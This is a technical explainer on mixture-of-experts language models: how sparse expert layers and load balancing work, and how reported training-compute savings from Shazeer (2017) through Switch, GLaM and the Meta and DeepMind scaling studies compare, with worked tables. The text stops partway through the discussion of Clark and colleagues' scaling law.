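# Mixture-of-experts language models and how far they have raised training efficiency, 2017 to 2026

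## How a sparse expert layer works and how its saving is measured

A mixture-of-experts language model, also called a sparse model, is a neural network that stores many interchangeable sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Tokens are words or parts of words, and the model learns by predicting them. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on every token, so a model twice as large needs about twice as much computation per token. A sparse model can grow without a proportional increase in computation, because it uses only some of its parameters on each token. Kimi K3, a 2026 model, stores 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them on any one token, according to the survey of released models in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026).

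Researchers had combined expert networks since the early 1990s, but the sparse layer that language models use today goes back to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), written mostly at Google Brain. Its appeal is that a model can store more parameters while doing nearly the same amount of arithmetic. How much training computation this saves depends heavily on how the saving is measured.

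### From one feed-forward block to many

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and the feed-forward blocks between these layers process each token's vector separately. A feed-forward block multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it, usually to four times its width, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix that shrinks it back. In symbols, FFN(x) = φ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. These blocks hold most of a transformer's parameters. They hold 90 percent in PaLM, a dense Google model with 540 billion parameters, according to *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

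An expert layer replaces the single block with E separate feed-forward blocks, each with its own weights, and adds a router, usually one small matrix. For each token the layer then does the following:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector x by its matrix, which yields one score per expert, h₁ to h_E.
2. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one: pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ).
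3. The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights. The others do no arithmetic for this token.
4. Each chosen expert processes x, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights: y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts.

If the two chosen experts have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the output is 0.5 times the first expert's result plus 0.3 times the second's. The next token may go to two different experts, so a large batch of text normally uses every expert.

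The choice in step 3 is all-or-nothing, but ordinary gradient descent can still train the router along with the rest of the model. Each pᵢ multiplies an expert's output, so a small change in pᵢ changes the model's predictions. Shazeer and colleagues conjectured that k had to be at least two, so that the router could learn by comparing experts. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) sent each token to a single expert and found that the model trained well.

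### One small layer in numbers

In a model with vectors of width 1,024, a dense feed-forward block with the usual fourfold expansion has a hidden width of 4,096 and therefore 2 × 1,024 × 4,096, or about 8.4 million, parameters. An expert layer could instead have 64 experts, each with a hidden width of 1,024, and a router that selects four of them for each token. The four selected experts have the same combined hidden width as the dense block. Each expert has about 2.1 million parameters, and the router adds 64 × 1,024, or about 66,000. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and each parameter in use requires about two FLOPs per token, a multiplication and an addition.

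| | Dense block | Expert layer, 4 of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored | 8.4 million | 134.3 million |
| Parameters used per token | 8.4 million | 8.5 million |
| FLOPs per token, forward pass | 16.8 million | 16.9 million |

The expert layer stores sixteen times as many parameters and does less than one percent more arithmetic. When counted over the whole model, the quantities in the first and second rows are called total parameters and active parameters, respectively. The activation ratio is the share of a layer's experts that runs on each token, here 4/64, or 6.25 percent. A lower ratio means a sparser model.

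The ratio for a whole model is always higher, because attention runs on every token. An attention layer of this width adds about 4.2 million parameters, which brings the pair of layers to 138.5 million total and 12.6 million active, or 9.1 percent. Tao and colleagues distinguish the two ratios, but many papers do not. Some report the complement instead and call it "sparsity". *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines sparsity as the share of inactive experts, which would be 93.75 percent here. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) defines it as the share of inactive parameters, which would be 90.9 percent for the same pair of layers.

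The 60 idle experts require no arithmetic for that token, but they still occupy memory and must be updated during training. These two requirements account for most of the gap between theoretical and practical savings.

### Why a router left alone overuses a few experts

Shazeer and colleagues observed that an uncorrected router tends to keep choosing the same few experts. The imbalance reinforces itself because an expert that happens to receive more tokens early on gets more training, which makes it more useful, and the router then scores it even higher. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) shows this happening in an open model trained without correction. In the first expert layer, all tokens initially went to one expert, and a second expert later received some of them. The rest stayed almost unused, "dead weights" that took up memory.

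Experts usually sit on different chips, and an overloaded chip delays the others. Fedus and colleagues gave each expert a fixed capacity per batch, and tokens beyond that capacity skipped the layer.

The standard remedy, load balancing, adds a penalty to the training loss. In the version of Fedus and colleagues, the penalty is α · E · Σ fᵢPᵢ, where E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives that expert, and α is a small constant, typically 0.01. With 64 experts, E · Σ fᵢPᵢ equals 1 when routing is perfectly even and 64 when every token goes to one expert with full weight. The fractions fᵢ change in jumps and provide no gradient, but the Pᵢ vary smoothly, so training can reduce the penalty by lowering the router weights of experts that already receive many tokens.

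In tests by Muennighoff and colleagues, the penalty lowered the loss within a few billion tokens. They suspect that it also limits the model's performance, because it forces roughly equal use of the experts even where some should be used more. Tao and colleagues describe a failure they call token gerrymandering, in which the penalty falls while the imbalance grows, though their evidence is an analytic example and a single training run.

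### What a training run costs, and how to spend it well

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts. It is the average, over tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2.5 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 8 percent, and a loss of 2.4 means about 9 percent. Even a small reduction in loss can take a great deal of computation.

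The usual estimate of that computation comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*: about 6 FLOPs per parameter per training token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting loss, gives the breakdown. The forward pass takes 2 FLOPs per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, takes twice as many. For a sparse model only the active parameters count, so

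training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

Abnar and colleagues found that six FLOPs per active parameter per training token is a good estimate of the compute needed to train a sparse model. For OLMoE, which has roughly 1 billion active parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens, this gives 3 × 10²² FLOPs. A dense model with OLMoE's full 6.9 billion parameters would have needed about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs for the same text. The formula leaves out some computation, including the router's, which stops being negligible when there are very many experts.

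A fixed budget can buy a large model trained on little text or a small one trained on a lot. Loss in dense models follows a formula of roughly this shape, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

L(N, D) = c + a/N^α + b/D^β.

The constant c is the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows (α here is an exponent, unrelated to the penalty weight above). The budget fixes N × D, so lowering one term raises the other. A compute-optimal run uses the N and D that minimize their sum. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find this balance and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same compute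 and four times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter.

Developers often exceed the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters on purpose, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterwards. OLMoE, for example, was trained on about 3,900 tokens per active parameter.

The best way to divide a training budget between the number of tokens and the arithmetic on each token also changes when a model is sparse. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fitted this division for a layout close to the worked layer above, with 64 experts, four of them chosen for each token, plus one that always runs. At a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, its formulas give an optimum of about 22 billion tokens for a dense model and about 34 billion for a sparse one, which does correspondingly less arithmetic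 on each token. A comparison that uses the same recipe for both models therefore trains at least one of them away from its best setting.

### The compute multiplier and four ways to get it

The compute multiplier is the training compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by what the sparse model needs:

multiplier = C_dense / C_sparse, at equal loss.

A multiplier of 2 means the sparse model matches the dense model's performance with half the compute. Tian and colleagues call this quantity "efficiency leverage", and studies of progress in AI software call it a compute-equivalent gain.

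The definition does not specify which dense model to use or how long to train each side. An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a sparse model with 1 billion active parameters reaches a target loss after 50 billion tokens, using 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Suppose also that, with its training software, it processes two thirds as many tokens per second as a dense model of the same active size.

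| Comparison | Sparse run | Dense run that reaches the same loss | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps, same active size | 1B active, 50B tokens | 1B, 300B tokens | 6× |
| Wall-clock time, same active size | as above, at two thirds of the speed | 1B, 300B tokens | 4× |
| FLOPs at a fixed number of tokens | 1B active, 50B tokens | 7B, 50B tokens | 7× |
| FLOPs, each side compute-optimal | 0.7B active, 70B tokens | 3.5B, 70B tokens | 5× |

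All four figures are correct, and a paper could report any of them as the saving from the same sparse design.

The simplest way to measure the saving is to count training steps, where one step is one update on a batch of fixed size, but this tends to overstate it. Fedus and colleagues compared a Switch model with 64 experts against T5-Base, a dense model that does the same arithmetic per token. The sparse model needed 60,000 steps to match what T5-Base reached in 450,000, a factor of 7.5. In wall-clock time on identical hardware, the factor was 7. Both figures depend on comparison with a small dense model that has to train for a very long time to catch up. The same sparse model was only 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, which uses 3.5 times as many FLOPs per token and learns faster than T5-Base.

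Savings in wall-clock time depend on the training system as well as the model's design, so better engineering can raise them without changing the model. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and a sparse one with 1.3 billion active and 6.9 billion total, on 128 GPUs each, for 130 billion tokens. The sparse model matched the dense model's final quality with about a third of the tokens, and so about a third of the FLOPs. But it processed only 23,600 tokens per second on each GPU, compared with 37,500 for the dense model, which reduced the saving in training time to roughly twofold. Tao and colleagues express the ratio of GPU-hours as the ratio of FLOPs times the ratio of processing speeds. In their illustration, a twofold advantage in FLOPs shrinks to 1.08 on poor infrastructure and 1.67 on good infrastructure.

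When both models see the same number of tokens, the multiplier simplifies to the ratio of their active parameter counts. In Tian and colleagues' test, a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters slightly outperformed a dense one with 6.1 billion after both had trained on the same trillion tokens, a saving of more than 7 times. Critics disagree about whether such fixed-token comparisons favour sparse or dense models. Du, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting MoE and Dense Speed-Accuracy Comparisons for LLM Training*, argue that they favour sparse models, because FLOP counts leave out the communication between chips that expert layers require. When they set budgets by measured step time and Chinchilla's rule instead, sparse models still did better than dense ones at all three sizes they tried, up to 29.6 billion parameters.

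Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* that holding the number of training tokens fixed as models grow understates the advantage of sparse models. Both sparse and dense models end up badly undertrained, but they argue that this hurts sparse models more, since those need longer training to show their advantage. When each kind of model uses its best split of compute between model size and training tokens, their fitted formulas predict that a sparse model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs matches a dense one trained with 20 times as much compute. The multiplier exceeds 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOPs, but that figure is a long extrapolation from runs with at most 3.7 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens.

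Of the four, the compute-optimal figure is the best guide to what the design itself contributes, because neither side is held back by a badly chosen recipe. It is also the most expensive to obtain, since it requires fitting a curve to a series of runs on each side, and at large budgets it usually relies on extrapolation. It still ignores memory and communication, so the reduction in arithmetic it measures may not save a developer money.

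### Gains that change with scale

A multiplier measured on small models is useful for large ones only if it stays the same, and it need not. Two invented cases:

- Scale-independent gain: 3× for a sparse run of 10²⁰ FLOPs, and 3× for one of 10²⁴.
- Scale-dependent gain: 3× for a sparse run of 10²⁰ FLOPs, and 9× for one of 10²⁴.

The difference comes from the slope of the loss curves. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls with compute C as C^(−s). If dense and sparse models share the same exponent s, their curves run parallel on logarithmic axes and the multiplier is constant. If the sparse exponent is larger by a factor r, the multiplier grows in proportion to C^(r−1). A slope 12 percent steeper raises the multiplier from 3 to 9 over four orders of magnitude of compute, and a difference in slope that small is easy to miss in small runs.

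*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured a case outside sparse models, comparing transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Most of the other changes the paper tested, such as newer activation functions and normalisation, gave small gains that hardly changed with scale.

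Abnar and colleagues found that greater sparsity lowered the loss at about the same rate at every budget they tried. But a dense model needs more compute for each further reduction in loss than for the one before, so the same gap in loss between sparse and dense models corresponds to a larger multiplier in a larger run.

Researchers disagree about how the saving from sparse experts changes with scale. Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, measured a saving of about 4 times at modest budgets, which shrank as models grew. Krajewski and colleagues found that the saving increased with scale, as did Tian and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues, relying on earlier literature, counted mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2. The blog post *Mixture of Experts* says that the gain persists with scale, which it calls rare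 among changes to the transformer, and that each further increase in sparsity adds less.

The disagreement matters because developers moved to smaller experts and lower activation ratios over the same years in which they trained larger models. With a gain like the one in the second invented case, a developer who changed only the budget would see the multiplier triple, and an outside observer could mistake the rise for a series of inventions. The same ambiguity affects estimates of how much further research will improve AI software. Has the multiplier kept growing since 2017, and if so, was that because of better designs or larger training runs?

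## 2017 to 2021: the first very large sparse models and their reported speed-ups

Google researchers made the earliest large measurements of how much sparse experts save, publishing increasingly large sparse models between 2017 and 2021. Most of the savings they reported were between 2.5 and 17 times. Much of the variation comes from what they measured, which ranged from arithmetic operations to megawatt-hours, and from which dense model they chose for comparison.

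### Sparse experts between recurrent layers

Researchers divided work among experts long before they used experts to save computation. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues described a method in which each network learned to handle a subset of the training cases, and used it to split a vowel-discrimination task among very simple networks. Their gate was a softmax, according to *An Introduction to the Practical and Theoretical Aspects of Mixture-of-Experts Modeling* (2017). A softmax gives every expert some weight, so every expert had to run on every input.

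Shazeer and colleagues made the gate sparse, placing an expert layer between two LSTM layers and running four experts on each word. Each model in their main series used about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per word, whether it had 4 experts or 4,096. The model with 4,096 experts had 24 percent lower perplexity than ordinary models that used the same amount of computation per word. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this is a drop in loss of about 0.27.

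After ten passes over the same text, a sparse model had a perplexity of 34.1, compared with 34.7 for the best published LSTM. The sparse model did 6 percent as much arithmetic per word, a 17-fold reduction. GPU time fell only about 8-fold, from 59 hours on 32 GPUs to 15 hours on 16 GPUs of the same type. The operation count excludes the output layer, which scores a vocabulary of nearly 800,000 words, and the sparse model also did fewer operations per second on each GPU.

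With a larger corpus of 100 billion words, the best sparse model had 65,536 experts and a perplexity 39 percent below the baseline. Doubling the number of experts, which brought the model to 137 billion parameters, made the result worse, and Shazeer and colleagues tentatively attributed this to too much sparsity. Extra experts helped more after 100 billion words of training than after 10 billion.

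Two penalties in the training loss kept the experts in use, one for uneven router weights and one for uneven numbers of words per expert. Without them, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load and the test perplexity was 39.8. With both at moderate strength, the busiest expert's load fell to 1.14 times the average and the perplexity to 35.6.

Sparse routing also leaves each expert with few words to process at a time, and chips are efficient only when they process many words together. If a router sends each word to 4 of 4,096 experts, a batch of 4,096 words gives each expert four words on average. Shazeer and colleagues therefore pooled the batches of many devices. Each device had its own copy of the ordinary layers, but all the devices shared a single copy of each expert.

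### GShard: 2,048 experts on 2,048 cores

*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) brought this arrangement to the transformer. The paper introduced software, also called GShard, for splitting a model across chips. A programmer marks how to divide a few large arrays, and the compiler works out how to divide the rest. In the paper's translation models, an expert layer replaced every other feed-forward block, and each expert was the size of an ordinary block. The models ran on as many cores of Google's TPU chips as there were experts in a layer, so each core held one expert from each expert layer and a full copy of the rest of the model.

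A token passes through such a layer as follows:

1. The router picks the two experts with the largest weights and rescales those weights to sum to one.
2. The better expert always gets the token if it has room. The other gets it with a probability of twice its weight, so an expert with a weight of 0.1 gets the token one time in five. Skipping experts with small weights saves room for other tokens.
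3. Each expert accepts only a fixed number of tokens, its expert capacity. If both experts are full, the token overflows. The layer then adds nothing to it, and its vector moves on unchanged through the residual connection, a shortcut around the layer.
4. The cores exchange tokens so that each one reaches its experts, and then exchange the results back.

With 128 experts, these exchanges took 16 percent of the forward-pass running time of an expert layer and its neighbouring transformer layer, and with 2,048 they took 36 percent.

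Lepikhin and colleagues trained the models to translate 100 languages into English and scored them with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations.

| Model | Total parameters | TPU core-years | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 experts, 36 layers | 600 billion | 22.4 | 44.3 |
| 512 experts, 36 layers | 150 billion | 15.5 | 43.7 |
| 128 experts, 36 layers | 37 billion | 6.1 | 39.0 |
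| 128 experts, 12 layers | 12.5 billion | 1.9 | 36.7 |
| Dense, 96 layers | 2.3 billion | about 235.5 | 36.9 |

The largest sparse model scored 7.4 points higher than the dense model and used a tenth of the chip time. The smallest sparse model scored almost as high as the dense model with less than a hundredth of the chip time, but it did worse on languages with little training text.

The tenfold gap in chip time greatly overstates the contribution of sparsity. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) puts the active parameters of the 600-billion-parameter model at 1.5 billion. That model and the dense one were each trained on roughly a trillion tokens, so the dense run did less than twice as much arithmetic, by the usual formula of 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token. Most of the gap must therefore reflect how well the two runs used their chips. Lepikhin and colleagues trained the dense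 model with a different system, GPipe, which places successive groups of layers on different chips. The 12-layer sparse model should have about a third of the active parameters of the 36-layer ones, or 0.5 billion, which would put its arithmetic at about a fifth of the dense model's.

Adding experts was already bringing smaller gains. In the 12-layer models, going from 128 experts to 512 added 3.3 BLEU points, and going from 512 to 2,048 added 1.3. Lepikhin and colleagues also tried a 60-layer model with a trillion parameters, but left it out of their results because it was numerically unstable.

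### Switch Transformer: one expert per token

GShard's second expert adds arithmetic and communication for every token. Fedus and colleagues removed it, since a router can learn with a single expert.

The test used 128 experts on 32 TPU cores and compared sending each token to one expert with sending it to two. When each expert had room for exactly an even share of the tokens, the one-expert model reached a target loss of 1.50 in 62.8 hours and the two-expert model in 80.1. The one-expert model's loss after 100,000 steps was also slightly lower, at 1.561 against 1.572. With twice as much room per expert, the two-expert model was slightly faster, at 68.7 hours against 72.8. A second expert therefore helped only when the experts had plenty of spare capacity, which takes up scarce memory in a large model. Some of the difference in hours may come from the implementation, since the two-expert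 model unexpectedly ran more slowly at one of the smaller capacities.

#### Capacity and balance in a worked case

Fedus and colleagues set each expert's capacity by dividing the number of tokens in a batch by the number of experts and multiplying by a capacity factor. They tried factors from 1 to 2.

In an invented example, a router divides a batch of 800 tokens among four experts, A to D. An even share is 200 tokens, so a capacity factor of 1.25 limits each expert to 250. If the router sends 400 tokens to A, 160 each to B and C, and 80 to D, expert A processes 250 tokens and the other 150 skip the layer. B, C and D have 350 empty places between them, and the chips do arithmetic on those too, because TPU programs need arrays of a fixed size. A larger capacity factor would make fewer tokens skip the layer but waste more computation.

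The auxiliary balancing loss, α · E · Σ fᵢPᵢ, discourages such a split. The token fractions fᵢ are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If the router's average weights Pᵢ are 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15, the sum is 0.305. With four experts (E = 4) and α = 0.01, the penalty is 0.0122, compared with 0.01 under perfect balance. Raising an expert's average weight raises the penalty at a rate of α · E · fᵢ, which is 0.02 for A and 0.004 for D, so lowering A's weight reduces the penalty fastest. Shifting 0.1 of average weight from A to D cuts the penalty to 0.0106.

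The constant α must be large enough to balance the experts but small enough not to distort what the model learns. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main loss. At that setting, typically fewer than 1 percent of tokens overflowed. Later models also use other balancing methods.

#### Keeping the training stable

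Hard routing choices can make training unstable, and low-precision arithmetic makes the problem worse. GShard's main models used 32-bit numbers throughout. When Fedus and colleagues trained a 32-expert model in bfloat16, a faster 16-bit format, it diverged. They then kept 32-bit numbers for the router alone, and the model matched the loss of a fully 32-bit run while training 20 percent faster.

Fedus and colleagues also cut the variance of the initial weights to a tenth of the usual value. After 3,500 steps, the average loss over three runs was 2.72, compared with 3.60 at the usual variance, and almost all the variation between runs was gone. Even with both fixes, Switch-XXL, the model with the most arithmetic per token, was sometimes unstable. They did not train it for the full million steps used for the largest T5 model.

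#### The speed-ups over T5

T5 is a family of dense Google models that learn by filling in missing stretches of text. The 64-expert Switch model reached the same final loss as T5-Base about 7 times faster, on the same hardware and with the same arithmetic per token. It needed more memory, because it stored about 3.8 billion parameters, compared with 223 million for T5-Base.

The length of training favoured the sparse model. Fedus and colleagues used batches of about a million tokens for the models they later fine-tuned on specific tasks. At that batch size, the 450,000 steps that T5-Base needed come to about 470 billion tokens, or more than 2,000 per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule.

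Adding more experts beyond this point lowered the loss only slightly. In one set of runs, going from the dense model to 3.8 billion total parameters lowered the loss by 0.192, and increasing the total to 14.7 billion lowered it by only another 0.017.

The reported speed-up over the largest T5 model, the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, was smaller. Fedus and colleagues built two sparse models to compare with it. Switch-XXL has 395 billion total parameters and does the same amount of arithmetic per token as T5-XXL. Switch-C has 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts per layer, and does about a seventh as much. The researchers reported that Switch-C reached a fixed perplexity 4 times as fast as T5-XXL with the same computing resources.

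Switch-C reached a loss of 1.096 after 250,000 steps, and T5-XXL reached 1.095 after 500,000. Switch-C therefore needed half as many steps, each with a seventh of the arithmetic, so it used about a fourteenth of the arithmetic in total. If the fourfold speed-up is right, each Switch-C step took about half as long as a T5-XXL step. Time fell much less than arithmetic, probably because of communication among the experts.

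A lower loss also did not bring equal gains on every task. Switch-C and Switch-XXL had similar losses, but after further training on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, Switch-C scored 87.7 and Switch-XXL 89.6. Switch-XXL, trained on about half as much text as T5-XXL, did better than T5 at answering trivia questions from memory (47.5 percent against 42.9) but worse on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests (87.5 against 89.3). Total parameters seem to help a model store facts more than reason.

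### GLaM against GPT-3

The GShard and Switch models had few active parameters for their size. GLaM has 1.2 trillion parameters. Of these, 96.6 billion are active, over 60 times as many as in Switch-C. Every second layer has 64 experts, and the router chooses two of them for each token, an activation ratio of 3.1 percent. Like GPT-3, OpenAI's dense 175-billion-parameter model, GLaM predicts the next token and can attempt a task from a few examples in its input, without further training.

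Du and colleagues reported that GLaM beat GPT-3 on average over 29 tasks with about half the FLOPs per token and a third of the training energy. Given a few examples per task, GLaM averaged 68.1 and GPT-3 averaged 65.2. The table below also estimates total training FLOPs, assuming that training takes three times as many FLOPs per token as the forward pass alone.

| | GPT-3 | GLaM, full run | GLaM, partway |
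|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 600 billion | 280 billion |
| Forward-pass FLOPs per token | 350 billion | 180 billion | 180 billion |
| Total training FLOPs | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| Training energy | 1,287 MWh | 456 MWh | 213 MWh |

The full GLaM run did as much arithmetic as GPT-3's, because it trained on twice as many tokens with half the FLOPs for each. Its energy saving therefore came entirely from using less energy per operation. At 280 billion tokens, when GLaM matched or slightly exceeded GPT-3's scores, it had used a sixth of the energy and about half the arithmetic. Newer hardware and software account for a factor of about 3 in that sixfold saving, and the model and its data account for the remaining factor of about 2. Du and colleagues credit the sparse design, the TPU-v4 chips and the compiler software.

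Sparsity is again only part of the reason for the remaining factor of 2. GLaM was trained on web pages that a classifier had selected for quality, and Du and colleagues showed that this filtering improved the results of a smaller sparse model.

Du and colleagues' comparisons within the GLaM family are cleaner because the sparse and dense models trained on the same data and used similar FLOPs per token. The sparse models did better overall and needed fewer tokens to reach a given score. On language-understanding tasks, sparse and dense models performed about equally at small sizes, and the sparse models did better at larger ones. Du and colleagues plotted these results against chip time and did not reduce them to a single multiplier.

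### Which figures are compute multipliers

The last column below gives each result as a compute multiplier, the ratio of arithmetic used at similar quality, as far as the published figures allow.

| Comparison | Factor | What it counts | Ratio of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of 2017 and best LSTM | 17 | operations per word | 17, without the output layer |
| GShard with 12.5B parameters and dense 2.3B | 124 | TPU core-years | about 5 |
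| Switch with 64 experts and T5-Base | 7.5 | training steps | 7.5 |
| Same Switch model and T5-Large | 2.5 | hours | more than 3.5 |
| Switch-C and T5-XXL | 4 | hours | about 14 |
| Switch-XXL and T5-XXL | at least 2 | training steps | at least 2 |
| GLaM partway and GPT-3 | 6 | energy | about 2 |

Core-years, hours and energy depend on chips and software as well as compute, so ratios of them are not compute multipliers. The converted GShard and GLaM figures don't quite qualify either, because they are based on test scores instead of loss, and GLaM and GPT-3 were trained on different text. The LSTM figure is a ratio of arithmetic operations at nearly equal loss, but it leaves out a compute-heavy layer and applies to a kind of network that transformers soon replaced.

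The remaining comparisons, with T5, are between transformers at equal loss. In the T5-Base and Switch-XXL comparisons, the sparse and dense models did the same arithmetic per token, so a ratio of steps is also a ratio of FLOPs. The T5-Large figure is a lower bound, because the sparse model needed fewer steps than T5-Large and also used 3.5 times fewer FLOPs per token. These multipliers were measured with one training recipe, not with compute-optimal training, and the two results against T5-XXL show that they depend heavily on the shape of the sparse model. All of them come from experts as large as ordinary feed-forward blocks and dense models from before Chinchilla, so they are a historical baseline and not an estimate for current models.

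The T5 results also suggest that the advantage may depend on scale. After 500,000 steps, sparse models with the same arithmetic per token had a loss 0.250 lower than T5-Base, 0.173 lower than T5-Large and 0.087 lower than T5-XXL. The last figure probably understates the advantage, because T5-XXL trained on an easier version of the text and the sparse model compared with it had half as many experts as the other sparse models. A smaller gap in loss also doesn't always mean a smaller compute multiplier. GLaM's language-understanding scores suggest instead that the advantage grows with size, whereas Artetxe and colleagues soon found that the saving shrank as models grew.

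## 2021 to 2023: studies that found the advantage shrinking with scale

In December 2021, researchers at Meta compared sparse and dense models over a wide range of sizes and found that the compute saving from sparse models halved as the models grew. Two months later, a DeepMind study fitted a formula to a similar trend, which implied that sparse experts would stop helping above a certain model size. Each group trained all its models on the same number of tokens, and later researchers attributed the shrinking advantage to that choice.

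### Meta's comparison: from four times to two

Artetxe and colleagues trained dense models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and four sparse models with 15 billion to 1.1 trillion. The sparse models followed GShard's layout and sent each token to two of the 512 experts in each expert layer. Every model processed 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3.

The researchers calculated the saving by interpolating, on a logarithmic scale, how much compute a sparse model would have needed to match each dense model's score. The table applies this method to their published average scores on six tasks, which the models attempted without examples or further training.

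| Dense model | Average score | Dense training FLOPs | Sparse training FLOPs, same score | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 66.8 | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 3.6× |
| 2.7 billion | 69.6 | 7.1 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 2.7× |
| 6.7 billion | 72.2 | 17.1 × 10²¹ | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 2.2× |
| 13 billion | 74.2 | 32.7 × 10²¹ | 16.6 × 10²¹ | 2.0× |

The perplexity results were similar, but the compute saving depended heavily on the test text. On held-out text from the training sources, sparse models matched dense ones that had used 8 to 16 times as much compute. On the Pile, a collection of 22 varied datasets, the factor was only 2 to 4.

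The largest sparse model had the same depth and width as the 6.7-billion-parameter dense model, but the second expert raised its training compute by 30 percent, so the two matched only roughly in compute. The sparse model scored 75.0 on the six tasks, against 72.2 for the dense one. On three of the tasks, with examples in the input, its lead was smaller, at 70.1 to 69.3. On mathematics problems from the Pile, the two were almost level, with perplexities of 7.63 and 7.66.

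Artetxe and colleagues warned that they had tested only one sparse configuration and had copied GPT-3's training settings, which might not suit sparse models.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) fitted a formula to 168 models. The dense models had 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The sparse versions had 2 to 512 experts in every second feed-forward layer and sent each token to one of those experts. Each model trained on 130 billion tokens.

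The study compared three kinds of router. S-BASE learns its choices and then adjusts them to spread tokens almost evenly over the experts. RL-R learns by reinforcement learning, with better predictions as the reward. HASH learns nothing and assigns each vocabulary item to a fixed expert. The same formula fitted all three:

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the underlying dense model, and the logarithms are to base 10. Ê is an adjusted version of the number of experts, E. For S-BASE, the fitted values are a = −0.082, b = −0.108, c = 0.009 and d = 1.104. Because a and b are negative, larger models and more experts both lower the loss.

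The interaction term, c log N log Ê, makes the benefit of experts depend on model size. The slope with respect to log Ê is b + c log N. For S-BASE this slope is −0.036 at 100 million parameters and −0.027 at 1 billion, so experts help less in the larger model. Separate fits at each size showed the same trend. Doubling the number of experts lowered the loss by about 2.4 percent in the smallest models and 1.3 percent in the largest.

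The adjustment from E to Ê handles a separate problem, which is that the gain from adding experts eventually levels off at any model size:

1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + (1/E_start − 1/E_max)⁻¹) + 1/E_max.

Ê equals E_start when there is one expert and approaches E_max as E grows without limit. For S-BASE, E_start is 1.847 and E_max is 314, so 64 experts count as 54 in the formula and 512 count as 195.

#### One model worked through

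Clark and colleagues translated the formula into an effective parameter count, the size of the dense model that would have the same loss. For an S-BASE model with N = 1 billion and 64 experts, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Ê is 53.8, and its logarithm is 1.731.
2. log L = −0.082 × 9 − 0.108 × 1.731 + 0.009 × 9 × 1.731 + 1.104 = 0.319, so the predicted loss is 2.09.
3. A dense model of the same size has Ê = 1.847, which gives a loss of 2.28.
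4. Keeping Ê at 1.847 and raising N until the loss falls to 2.09 gives N = 3.1 billion.

The sparse model is thus worth a dense one 3.1 times its size, which is a compute multiplier of 3.1 at a fixed number of tokens. Repeating the calculation at other sizes shows the decline:

| Underlying dense size | Effective parameter count with 64 experts | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 460 million | 4.6 |
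| 1 billion | 3.1 billion | 3.1 |
| 10 billion | 21 billion | 2.1 |
| 100 billion | 146 billion | 1.5 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.0 |

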